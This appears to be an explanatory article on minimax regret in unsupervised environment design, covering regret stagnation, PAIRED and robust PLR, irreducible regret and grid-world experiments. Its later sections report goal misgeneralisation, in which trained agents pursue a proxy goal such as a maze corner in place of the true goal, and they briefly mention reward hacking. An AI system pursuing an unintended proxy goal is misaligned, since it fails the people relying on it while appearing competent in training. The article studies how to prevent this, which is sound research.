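# Regret stagnation in environment design and refinements of the minimax regret objective

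## Environment design and the minimax regret game

Unsupervised environment design (UED) trains reinforcement learning agents in environments that an adversary, or some other selection rule, picks in response to the agent's performance. The most common rule favours environments with high regret, which is the gap between the best attainable score and the agent's score. If no policy can eliminate regret in some environments, the adversary can keep picking them, which leaves the agent no incentive to improve in the others. This failure is called regret stagnation. The proposed repairs are easiest to understand through the two-player game on which the rule is based.

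### Levels, policies and return

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to collect more reward over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes the designer as specifying what the agent should achieve and leaving the behaviour to emerge from training. Agents trained this way often fail in environments only slightly different from those they trained in, so designers usually train them on many variants. For example, the designer of a maze task can leave the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent's start as free parameters. A level, written θ, is one complete setting of these parameters.

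The agent generally cannot see which level it is in. In the standard maze benchmark, it observes only a five-by-five window of cells. Because of this partial observability, the agent must rely on its trajectory, the history of its observations and actions so far. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) therefore defines a policy π as a function from trajectories to probabilities over the next action. When two levels produce the same trajectory, the policy must assign the same action probabilities in both, even if the best moves are opposite.

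The return of a policy on a level is the reward it can expect to collect there, with later rewards counting for less:

U(π, θ) = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ rₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Domain randomisation, the simplest way to choose training levels, draws them from a fixed distribution, often a uniform one, regardless of how well the agent is doing. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020), which introduced the term UED, pointed out the method's main weakness: walls placed at random seldom form anything like a maze, so the agent rarely practises on one.

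### Regret

The regret of a policy on a level is the best return attainable there minus the return the policy gets:

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*_θ, θ) − U(π, θ)

The benchmark π*_θ is the best policy for level θ alone. It is a demanding benchmark, because whoever selects π*_θ knows the level in advance and the agent does not. A minimax regret policy is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as any policy can make it. In symbols, the set of such policies is

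Π_MMR = argmin over π of [ max over θ of Regret(π, θ) ]

Several policies may belong to this set. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret criterion in 1951 for decisions in which nobody can assign probabilities to the possible states of the world.

For a small example, suppose that a corridor ends in a fork and the agent must turn left or right. There are two levels, and the fork looks the same in both. In level A, turning left pays 10 and turning right pays 4. In level B, left pays 0 and right pays 2. The best attainable returns are therefore 10 in A and 2 in B, which gives these regrets:

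| | Return, left | Return, right | Regret, left | Regret, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level A | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Level B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A policy that always turns left has a maximum regret of 2, and one that always turns right has a maximum regret of 6. The agent can do better than either by randomising. If it turns left with probability p, its regret is 6(1 − p) in level A and 2p in level B. Raising p lowers the first and raises the second, so the maximum is smallest when they are equal, at p = 3/4. Both regrets are then 1.5, and no policy can guarantee less. This regret is unavoidable only because the agent cannot tell the levels apart. If the walls were red in A and blue in B, a policy that turned left at red and right at blue would have no regret in either level.

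### The game and its equilibrium

Regret-based UED treats training as a game between an agent, which picks a policy, and an adversary, which picks a probability distribution Λ over levels. The support of Λ is the set of levels with positive probability. The adversary's payoff is the agent's expected regret and the agent's payoff is its negative, so the game is zero-sum. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one if the players may randomise.

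At the fork, the equilibrium adversary picks level A with probability 1/4 and level B with probability 3/4. The agent's expected regret is then 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 if it turns left and 1/4 × 6 = 1.5 if it turns right, so it cannot lower its expected regret by changing how often it turns each way. If the agent turns left with probability 3/4, its expected regret is 1.5 on both levels, so the adversary cannot raise it by changing how often it picks each level.

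In any such game, the equilibrium policy is also a minimax regret policy. Let v be the expected regret at equilibrium. The adversary cannot raise the expected regret by switching to a single level, so the equilibrium policy's regret is at most v on every level. The agent cannot lower it by switching policies, so any other policy has an expected regret of at least v against the adversary's distribution. Since a maximum is never smaller than an average, any other policy must have a regret of at least v on some level. Hence no policy has a smaller maximum regret than the equilibrium policy.

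By the same argument, every level the adversary samples has regret exactly v, because none can have regret above v and their average regret is v. Equilibrium requires only that regret be at most v on levels outside the support.

If one policy can be optimal on every level, v is zero and the guarantee is as strong as possible. *SPADE* (2026) trains a reasoning agent against an environment designer rewarded by a form of regret. It proves that regret is zero on every environment at each pure equilibrium (one in which neither player randomises). The proof's assumptions guarantee that some policy is optimal everywhere, so the result does not apply to the agent at the fork, which has no such policy.

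### Why the adversary maximises regret

Earlier adversarial methods rewarded the adversary for making the agent's return as low as possible. At the fork, level B gives a lower return than level A whatever the agent does, so this adversary would always pick B. The agent would learn to always turn right, which gives a return of 2 in level B but gives up 6 in level A.

An adversary that minimises the agent's return does more harm when it can make levels impossible. In a maze, it can wall off the goal, so that every policy gets the same return and the agent has nothing to learn. Dennis and colleagues observed this effect in a simulated hopping robot whose joints the adversary could push. When they lifted the limits on the adversary's strength after 300 training iterations, the return-minimising adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. A regret-maximising adversary has no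 reason to do this, because even the best policy fails on an impossible level, so regret is zero. The same argument applies to newer systems. *SPADE* contrasts its regret reward with a plain reward for difficulty, which would not confine the designer to useful environments.

Dennis and colleagues tied these choices to classical rules for decisions under ignorance. Domain randomisation corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all states as equally likely. The lowest-return adversary corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which maximises the worst outcome, and the regret adversary corresponds to Savage's rule. They also proved a result that favours the regret adversary. Suppose that every return falls either in a band of successes or in a lower band of failures, and that the gap between the bands is wider than either band. If some policy succeeds on every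 level where success is possible, then every minimax regret policy does too.

The theorem holds because a policy that succeeds on every solvable level has a return in the same band as the best policy's on each level, so its regret is always smaller than the gap. A policy that fails on a solvable level has regret there at least as large as the gap, so it cannot be minimax regret. The theorem assumes that expected returns fall inside the bands, so it doesn't cover policies that solve a level only some of the time.

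Choosing the policy with the highest average score can favour one that fails on a level another policy solves. Suppose there are five equally likely levels, and a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 on all five, while another scores 100 on four and 0 on the fifth. The second has the higher average, 80 to 75. If these are the only two policies, the largest regret is 25 for the first and 75 for the second, so minimax regret selects the first.

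### Approximating the game: PAIRED and robust PLR

Computing regret exactly requires the best policy for every level, which is rarely available. The first regret-based UED algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design; Dennis et al., 2020), uses a second learner in place of the best policy. An adversary builds a level and two agents play it. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train, and the antagonist is the benchmark. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return over several attempts minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this estimate, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

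An impossible level gives the adversary no reward, since both agents fail on it. If the task also gives more reward for faster solutions, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. As the protagonist masters easy levels, the adversary has to build harder ones. The protagonist's policy is minimax regret if the three players reach a Nash equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist jointly play their best response to that policy. In tests on hand-designed mazes absent from training, PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against a lowest-return adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained with domain randomisation solved neither.

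Learning to build levels was difficult, so the next step was to search for them. Prioritised level replay (PLR) draws levels at random, scores each by how much the agent seems likely to learn from it, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer for repeated training. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a modified version called robust PLR. At each step, robust PLR randomly chooses either to draw a new level, run the agent on it and compute a regret score without updating the policy, or to take a level from the buffer, train the agent on it and update the level's score. High-scoring levels replace low-scoring ones in the buffer.

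Discarding the data from fresh levels has a theoretical justification. Suppose a regret-maximising selector supplies a share p of the training levels and a random generator supplies the rest. If returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, the equilibrium policy's worst-case regret can exceed the optimum by as much as 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p). Training only on selected levels sets p to 1 and removes this excess. In a car-racing task, robust PLR beat the original PLR on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, with half as many policy updates. In mazes, both versions needed well under 250 million training steps to surpass the result PAIRED reached after 3 billion.

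These guarantees hold at equilibrium, but Jiang and colleagues state that nothing ensures training will reach it. Robust PLR also depends on its random generator to produce useful levels.

### Two estimates of regret

Robust PLR has no antagonist, so it scores a level from the agent's own experience. Both of its usual scores use the value function V(s), the agent's learned prediction of its future return from state s.

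Positive value loss averages the agent's pleasant surprises over an episode of T steps:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Aₜ, 0), where Aₜ = Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ

The inner sum runs to the end of the episode. Each δₖ is a one-step prediction error, rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ), and λ is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets how much later errors count. A large Aₜ means that the episode went better than predicted from step t onwards. The score is high where the agent has recently done better than its value function predicted. This suggests that the agent can still improve, but it doesn't measure how far the agent is from the best policy.

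Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) replaces part of that self-comparison with a record of past success:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ [R_max − V(sₜ)]

R_max is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level, used as a proxy for the best attainable return. In tasks that give rewards throughout the episode, Jiang and colleagues estimated regret at the starting state as R_max − V(s₀).

Both estimates can be far below the true regret. If an agent has never solved a solvable maze, and correctly predicts that it will fail again, R_max and V are both near zero and so is the score, although the true regret is as high as it can be. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that for this reason the two scores favour levels the agent already solves often. The estimates can also be too high. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents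 in Open-Ended Worlds*, warns that misestimated regret can draw training towards tasks where the agent does badly only because of randomness.

Replay methods had generally outperformed learned level builders, but Mead and colleagues found that replay fails in larger environments, where random sampling rarely produces difficult levels. Their alternative generates each level piece by piece as the agent explores it and scores the level with a new estimate based on how far the agent falls below its own predictions.

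## How training stops while some levels can still be improved

Even with exact regret values, an adversary could leave an agent with avoidable weaknesses. A minimax regret policy has regret of at most v on every level, where v is the expected regret at equilibrium. The objective does not favour policies that achieve lower regret than v on levels where that is possible. Beukman and colleagues trace regret stagnation to two consequences of this. First, the minimax regret game ranks all minimax regret policies equally, so chance and the agent's starting point typically determine which one training reaches. Second, once training reaches an equilibrium, the adversary's distribution stops changing, so the agent no longer trains on levels outside its support, even if another minimax regret policy would do much better on them.

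### The T-maze example

Beukman and colleagues illustrate the problem with two kinds of level. In a T-maze, the agent must turn left or right at a junction. The goal is at the end of the left arm in T-maze L and the right arm in T-maze R, but the two mazes look the same to the agent. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and taking the wrong arm gives −1. The other levels are ordinary mazes that give 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The example ignores discounting.

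Suppose the agent turns left with probability p. Its expected return in L is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and the best attainable return is 1, so its regret is 2(1 − p). In R its regret is 2p. The two regrets add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more. Setting p = 1/2 makes both exactly 1, which is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve.

In an ordinary maze, regret can never exceed 0.9. The largest regret of a policy that flips a coin in the T-mazes is therefore 1, whatever the policy does in ordinary mazes:

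| Policy | Regret, each T-maze | Regret, ordinary mazes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin, solves every ordinary maze | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flips a coin, solves no ordinary maze | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Both policies satisfy the minimax regret criterion, so it gives no reason to prefer the first, even though the second never reaches the goal of an ordinary maze.

The adversary has no reason to pick ordinary mazes. If it picks each T-maze half the time, the agent's expected regret is exactly 1 whatever the agent does, whereas an ordinary maze gives a regret of at most 0.9. Game theorists call an option strictly dominated if some other option, or some random mix of options, does better whatever the opponent does. The lecture notes *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* state that a strictly dominated option has zero probability in every Nash equilibrium, and give an example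 of an option that only a half-and-half mix of two others dominates. Ordinary mazes are dominated in the same way. L alone does not dominate them, because an agent that always turns left has no regret in L, but the mix of L and R does. Every equilibrium of this game therefore leaves out ordinary mazes.

Larger rewards in the ordinary mazes would only move the point at which learning stops. If the reward for solving one were 1.5, an agent that solved none of them would have a regret of 1.5 there, and the adversary would choose those mazes. Once the agent solved each one at least a third of the time, its regret there would be at most 1. The adversary would then gain nothing by choosing them over the T-mazes, even though the agent might still fail two times out of three.

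### Irreducible regret

The regret in the T-mazes is irreducible: some of it remains for every policy, because the agent cannot tell apart levels that need different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define irreducible regret for a distribution over levels:

Irr(Λ) = min over π of [ expected regret of π on levels drawn from Λ ]

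Here π ranges over the policies that the agent can follow given what it observes. The paper shows that any policy's expected regret on Λ is its shortfall from the best such policy for Λ as a whole, plus Irr(Λ). Training can remove the shortfall but not Irr(Λ).

Irreducible regret therefore depends on the mix of levels. An agent that only ever met L would learn to turn left and have no regret. If L appears with probability q and R with probability 1 − q, the best policy always takes the more likely arm, and the irreducible regret is 2 × min(q, 1 − q). This is largest at q = 1/2, the mix that the equilibrium adversary chooses. In general, the agent cannot lower its expected regret on the adversary's levels at equilibrium, so all of that regret is irreducible.

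Levels that look alike do not always produce irreducible regret. Two mazes may differ only in a wall behind the goal, in which case the same moves solve both. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, make this precise for a single decision by an agent that knows its observation history but not the hidden state. Irreducible regret is zero exactly when some action is optimal in every state that is possible given the history. When the best actions conflict, they give a lower bound. Suppose that states with total probability p₁ favour one action over all others by at least Δ₁, and states with total probability p₂ favour a different action by at least Δ₂. Then

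irreducible regret ≥ min(p₁Δ₁, p₂Δ₂)

With only two states and two actions, the bound is exact. In the T-mazes, each state has probability 1/2 and a wrong turn lowers the return by 2, so the bound is 1. With the equilibrium adversary's probabilities, the bound also equals the regret of 1.5 at the earlier fork.

### Where it comes from

Regret that the agent cannot eliminate can come from a hidden goal, as in the T-maze, or from missing observations. In one of their tests, Beukman and colleagues let the adversary blindfold the agent by replacing all its observations with zeros. All blindfolded mazes then look the same to the agent, although their shortest paths differ.

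The reward can also depend on a fact that the agent cannot see. Beukman and colleagues built a game with 64 levers, one of them correct, and let the adversary decide whether to show the agent which one. The correct lever gives a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1 if the answer is shown, and 10 and −10 if it is hidden. An agent that has to guess is right once in 64 tries on average, so its expected return is about −9.7 and its regret about 19.7. When the answer is shown, regret is at most 2. An agent can therefore ignore the answer when it is shown and still follow a minimax regret policy, as long as it guesses well enough when the answer is hidden.

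In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) list randomness in the environment as a further cause. Whether it is one depends on what counts as a level. If a level leaves chance events open, the best policy for that level faces them too, so they lower the benchmark along with the agent's return and create no regret of their own. Beukman and colleagues suggest that in random environments the level could include the random seed, which fixes every chance event in advance. The best policy for such a level is selected with those outcomes known, so they become information hidden from the agent, like the position of the goal.

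### When stagnation does harm

No training method can remove irreducible regret, so its presence alone is not a fault of the objective. According to Beukman and colleagues, it becomes a problem when other levels have lower regret that the agent could still reduce, and the agent can tell these levels from those with irreducible regret. Ordinary mazes meet both conditions, because their regret can fall from 0.9 to 0 and they do not look like T-mazes.

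A third T-maze shows why the second condition matters. It looks like the others and has its goal on the left, but its reward is only 0.5 or −0.5. Choosing a direction by coin flip leaves a regret of 0.5 there. The agent could remove this regret by always turning left, but that would raise its regret in R from 1 to 2. It therefore has to accept the 0.5 to keep its worst-case guarantee. An ordinary maze has no such trade-off, because the agent can change what it does there without changing what it does in a T-maze.

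How much stagnation costs depends on where the agent is used. The levels with the highest regret may be rare in practice, and minimax regret policies can differ greatly on the common ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues put a bound on the loss. On a deployment distribution D, the return of a minimax regret policy is within g of the best that any available policy could get, where

g = v − Irr(D)

They call g the irreducible regret gap. If D consists of T-mazes in equal numbers, g is zero and the policy is as good as any. If D consists only of ordinary mazes that one policy can solve, g is 1. The best return on those mazes is 0.9, so the bound allows a policy that never reaches a goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note that the agent has no incentive to reduce its regret on D further once that regret falls below v.

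An agent may still perform well, although the minimax regret objective does not ensure it. The agent may learn the ordinary mazes before the adversary stops generating them, or it may carry over skills from the levels it does practise on, as seems to have happened to some extent in the blindfold test.

### When it cannot arise

If one policy can be optimal on every level, v is zero and the minimax regret policies are exactly those that are optimal everywhere. Any level with regret left has more than v, so the adversary gains by choosing it, and the game has no equilibrium until the agent has nothing left to improve. A policy that is optimal on every level always exists when the agent can tell which level it is in, because it can then do whatever is best on each one. When Beukman and colleagues gave each of six levels its own opening observation, ordinary regret-based training reached zero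 regret on all six.

Under Meng and colleagues' condition, it is enough that at each step some action is optimal in every situation consistent with the agent's history, so the agent does not have to identify its level completely. Ordinary mazes often do not meet this condition. If faster solutions earn more reward, the best policy for a known maze goes straight to the goal, while the agent has to explore, so some regret remains even without T-mazes.

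This kind of regret does not necessarily stop the agent from solving mazes. The theorem of Dennis and colleagues on success and failure still applies if its conditions on the reward hold and some policy succeeds on every solvable level, however slowly. Stagnation can then leave the agent slower than necessary on some levels, but it cannot leave it failing on them. Mead and colleagues summarise this guarantee as depending on conditions on the reward, but the pair of T-mazes shows that it also depends on such a policy existing. Success in these mazes always gives a reward of 1 and failure always gives −1, which satisfies the conditions, yet no policy reliably solves both.

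### Impossible levels and failed convergence

Stagnation is a different problem from that of a return-minimising adversary, which tends to build impossible levels, although in both cases the agent trains on levels that have nothing more to teach it. Impossible levels have no regret, whereas each T-maze is solvable. A policy that happened to suit the maze would get the full reward of 1, while the agent averages 0, and the adversary chooses the maze because of this gap. Replacing return with regret therefore removes the incentive to build impossible levels but does not prevent stagnation.

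Failure to converge is a separate problem. Monette and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to reach equilibrium when both the agent and the level generator are neural networks, because little is known about when such games converge. They instead have the adversary adjust a probability for each level in a finite set. The adversary learns much faster than the agent and receives a bonus for spreading probability across levels. Under further assumptions, they prove that the best policy found during training approaches a local form of equilibrium, where neither player can gain much by changing its strategy slightly.

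Stagnation occurs because training converges. In the T-maze game, a perfect optimiser would lead the adversary to choose the two T-mazes and keep choosing them. Under stagnation, the agent's worst regret has reached v and the adversary's choices have settled, whereas when training fails to converge, the worst regret can stay above v and the adversary's choices may keep changing. Better optimisation can bring the worst regret down to v, but it gives the agent no reason to improve on levels where its regret is already below v.

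### Why a slower adversary only delays it

If the agent stops improving because the adversary has dropped the ordinary mazes, a natural response is to slow the adversary's learning. We can calculate the effect for a simple learning rule. Suppose the adversary chooses among three levels, L, R and an ordinary maze M, with equal probability at first. It then raises the logarithm of each level's probability at a rate of η times that level's regret, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

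Whatever the agent does, its regrets in L and R average exactly 1, while its regret in M is at most 0.9. The logarithm for M therefore falls behind the average of the other two by at least 0.1η per unit of time. After time t,

P(M) / √(P(L) × P(R)) ≤ e^(−0.1ηt)

The square root can be at most 1/2, so P(M) is at most half of e^(−0.1ηt). Halving η doubles the time this bound takes to reach any given value, but the bound still goes to zero. Over all of training, the agent practices on M for at most 5/η units of time. A slow enough adversary may give the agent time to master M, but it withdraws M whether or not the agent has finished learning it.

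The result does not depend on this particular rule. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) proves that dominated strategies die out under a broad class of continuous-time learning rules. They die out at an exponential rate under the rule above and disappear in finite time under some others.

A permanent bonus for spreading probability over many levels, by contrast, changes where training ends up. *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013) shows that under a lasting penalty of this kind, learning settles at quantal response equilibria, in which players favour better options without always choosing the best. If the adversary's payoff is its expected regret plus α times the entropy of its distribution (a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices), its best response gives each level a probability proportional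 to e^(regret/α). An unsolved M then keeps a probability of about 16% with α = 0.1 and about 0.3% with α = 0.02.

Even at the higher setting, the two T-mazes take up 84% of training, although everything the agent has to learn is in M. Beukman and colleagues accept that a slower adversary or a stronger entropy bonus could improve results, but argue that sampling remains inefficient as long as high regret does not mean that the agent can still learn.

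## The case for keeping plain minimax regret

Regret stagnation cannot arise when the agent can see which level it is in. The case for keeping plain minimax regret is strongest in such environments because the objective protects against failures there that training on a fixed distribution allows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this case in detail and calculate how much of the protection is lost when the agent has to act without knowing its level.

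### A guarantee without a prior

A designer who trains an agent on a fixed distribution must decide how often each level appears, and the agent's weaknesses will depend on that decision. If one level makes up a share p of training and the agent's average regret is ε, its regret on that level could be as high as ε/p. For example, an agent with a near-perfect average regret of 0.001 could have a regret of 1 on a level that appears once in a thousand episodes, which means complete failure when returns run from 0 to 1.

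A minimax regret policy has regret of at most v on every level, however rare, so its average regret over any mixture of levels is also at most v. The designer has to specify which levels are possible, but not how likely they are. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin. Its developers can describe the ways objects might lie in the bin, including in stacks, without knowing which arrangements are typical.

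An agent with bounded regret can still do harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to measuring performance only by its distance from the optimum, since an agent can fall short of the optimum and still be useful. They judge whether an agent is beneficial or harmful by comparison with the outcome expected if nobody deploys it. When v is zero, their objection has little force because the agent does as well as possible everywhere. When v is large, an agent within the bound might be merely slow, or it might do harm.

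### Proxy goals and distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply the guarantee to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns an unintended goal that matches the intended one in training, then capably pursues it in new situations where the two differ. In their main example, a mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese in a maze, but in nearly all the training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner. A mouse that learns to run to the corner does about as well in training as one that learns to look for cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the first mouse still runs efficiently to the corner.

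Reaching the corner is a proxy goal: it favours much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training levels, but very different behaviour in some new ones. The paper classifies levels by whether they separate the two goals:

- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- In a C-distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal gets a true return more than C below the best attainable.

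A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A maze where walls cut off the cheese is also non-distinguishing, because every policy gets a true return of zero. Most other mazes are distinguishing. The second definition requires at least one proxy-optimal policy to do badly, not all of them, because another might happen to pick up the cheese.

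Training on non-distinguishing levels gives the agent no incentive to abandon the proxy goal. The risk is therefore greatest when distinguishing levels make up a tiny share of training (α) but a large share of deployment (β).

The designer does not need to know the proxy goal or which levels are distinguishing. However, distinguishing levels must be available for training, and the reward must be correct in them. If every available level is ambiguous between two goals, training cannot separate them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof that training in an ambiguous environment may lead to goal misgeneralisation. The reward can also be wrong in distinguishing levels, because designers often write reward functions with common situations in mind. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes, as future work,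 extending minimax regret to uncertainty about how closely a proxy reward tracks the true one.

### Why a high average return is not enough

The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns methods such as domain randomisation, which maximise expected return on a fixed distribution. Real training stops short of the exact maximum, so the theorem assumes a final policy whose average return is within ε of the best, with returns between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, but its true return there is more than βC below the best.

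To prove this, the paper constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal on every level, even where it conflicts with the true goal. The policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so the policy's average loss in training is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

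For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and training comes within 0.01 of the best average return. A mouse that never goes after cheese outside the corner meets this standard. If the cheese is never in the corner in deployment, that mouse may never find it.

The theorem shows that such a policy is possible. Whether training finds it depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that do about equally well in training. Some evidence suggests that this bias can favour the proxy. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a simplified version of the cheese task with no inner walls. In one run, they placed the cheese at random in 60% of episodes and in the corner in the rest. The agent first moved up or left with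 equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, taking the cheese if it lay on the way, and only later learned to go directly to the cheese. Stopping training in the middle stage would have produced an agent that seeks the corner instead of the cheese.

Elliott and colleagues predicted such stages from a theory of an idealised learner that trades off regret against complexity. This learner switches from a simple policy to a more complex one after n episodes, when n/log n reaches the difference in the policies' complexity divided by the difference in their regret. When distinguishing levels are rarer, ignoring the cheese causes less regret on average, so the switch happens later. How closely ordinary training follows the idealised learner is an open question.

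### Why a low worst-case regret is enough

The second theorem covers policies whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible. If the agent can see which level it is in, any such policy achieves a return within ε of the best possible on the deployment distribution.

The proof is short. Let D be the deployment distribution. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so

expected regret on D ≤ largest regret on any level ≤ v + ε = ε

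The last step holds because v is zero when the agent can see its level. One policy can then achieve the best return on every level in D, so a policy's expected regret on D equals its shortfall from the best policy for D. This shortfall is therefore at most ε.

This bound does not depend on α, β, C or the proxy goal. It covers any change in the distribution, as long as the deployment levels are among those the adversary can choose. A mouse that ignores cheese outside the corner has high regret in every maze where it could have reached that cheese. The adversary can raise its payoff by choosing those mazes, even if they almost never appear in the original training distribution.

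Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that in these environments any policy within ε of the best return on every possible distribution must be an approximate minimax regret policy. Other training methods might find such a policy, but they can't protect against every shift without finding one. The adversary doesn't have to be perfect either. If the agent's policy is within ε of its best response to the adversary, and the adversary's distribution is within δ of its best response to the agent, the shortfall in deployment is at most ε + δ.

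The two theorems use the same ε, but the minimax regret standard is harder to meet. A policy with regret of at most ε on every level is also within ε of the best average return on any distribution of levels, whereas a policy with a good average may have large regret on rare levels. The difficulty is therefore in training, where the adversary must find the levels on which the agent fails. The theorems do not show whether practical algorithms can do this.

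### Tests in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three tasks on 13-by-13 grids with randomly placed walls, adapting them from environments in which Langosco and colleagues had demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in 2022. The agent sees the whole grid in each task.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
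| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, an agent that collects every key does well when keys are scarce, because it can use them all. When there are ten keys and three chests, the same agent takes long detours to collect keys it doesn't need. The classification is only approximate in this task, because the effect of collecting extra keys depends on the layout.

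The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying training distribution from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines. They then tested each trained agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. Training lasted 200 million steps in the cheese tasks and 400 million in Keys and Chests.

The comparison included domain randomisation and two regret-based methods, robust PLR and ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels). Robust PLR keeps high-regret levels in a buffer and trains only on those. ACCEL also makes random edits to levels from the buffer and keeps the edited versions that score highly. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls or the mouse's starting position but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. But once ACCEL had found a distinguishing level, it could fill the buffer with variations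 on it.

The experiments tested both regret-based methods with two estimates of regret. The "max-latest" estimate subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. The "oracle-latest" estimate uses the best possible return instead of that record, which a program calculates from shortest paths through the maze. In Keys and Chests, this means comparing 21,600 possible orders of collection. This is feasible in a small grid world but not in most complex tasks, so the oracle results indicate what better estimates might achieve.

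### What the adversaries found

Regret-based training usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels than domain randomisation. In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomisation learned to find the cheese only when distinguishing levels made up at least 10% of the underlying distribution. Every regret-based method learned to do so at 1%, and some at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle estimate was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Every other method failed in at least some tasks when the share was too low. Robust PLR with the max-latest estimate was the least robust regret-based method overall.

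The levels the adversaries chose explain most of these results. In all but one setting, they selected distinguishing levels more often than those levels occur in the underlying distribution. The exception was Keys and Chests with the max-latest estimate, where domain randomisation outperformed ACCEL. When chests are scarce, the agent seldom gets a high return by chance, so its best score on a distinguishing level stays low and the estimate leaves out most of the regret. ACCEL did worse than robust PLR in this setting, apparently because its edits produced more of the wrong levels.

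Lack of skill does not fully explain the agents' failures. In the cheese tasks, every method achieved high returns on non-distinguishing levels, and agents that did badly on distinguishing levels often reached the corner or the dish instead. In Keys and Chests, failing agents tended to carry more keys than they could use.

Longer training did not remove the advantage of the regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising at a share of 0.1% when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. For the same number of training steps in the cheese tasks, the regret-based methods took 80 minutes to run and domain randomisation took 40, because the regret-based methods also had to play levels to score them.

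The thresholds depend on the details of each task. In Cheese on a Dish, the designers gave the agent six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn. With one copy of each, all the methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Langosco and colleagues earlier found that making 2% of levels distinguishing was enough to prevent misgeneralisation in CoinRun, a platform game.

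When the underlying distribution contained no distinguishing levels, the adversaries in the main experiments could not find any. A variant of ACCEL that could move the cheese to a random position, or change the numbers of keys and chests, still filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and could prevent misgeneralisation. In theory, the adversary can choose any possible level, but in practice it can choose only levels that the generator and the edits can produce. This limit also appeared on a smaller scale when tests moved the cheese around a single maze and some agents still failed to reach it in certain positions.

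An adversary that minimises return gave no such protection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues converted robust PLR and two versions of ACCEL to this objective and tested them in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests. The agents did badly even on non-distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the mazes in the buffer were unsolvable in most runs, whereas about 18% of the mazes the generator produced with the cheese in the corner were unsolvable.

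Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding rare levels with high regret. But in Keys and Chests, the more flexible search did worse, so a stronger adversary helps only if its estimate of regret is good enough to guide its search.

### When the agent cannot see its level

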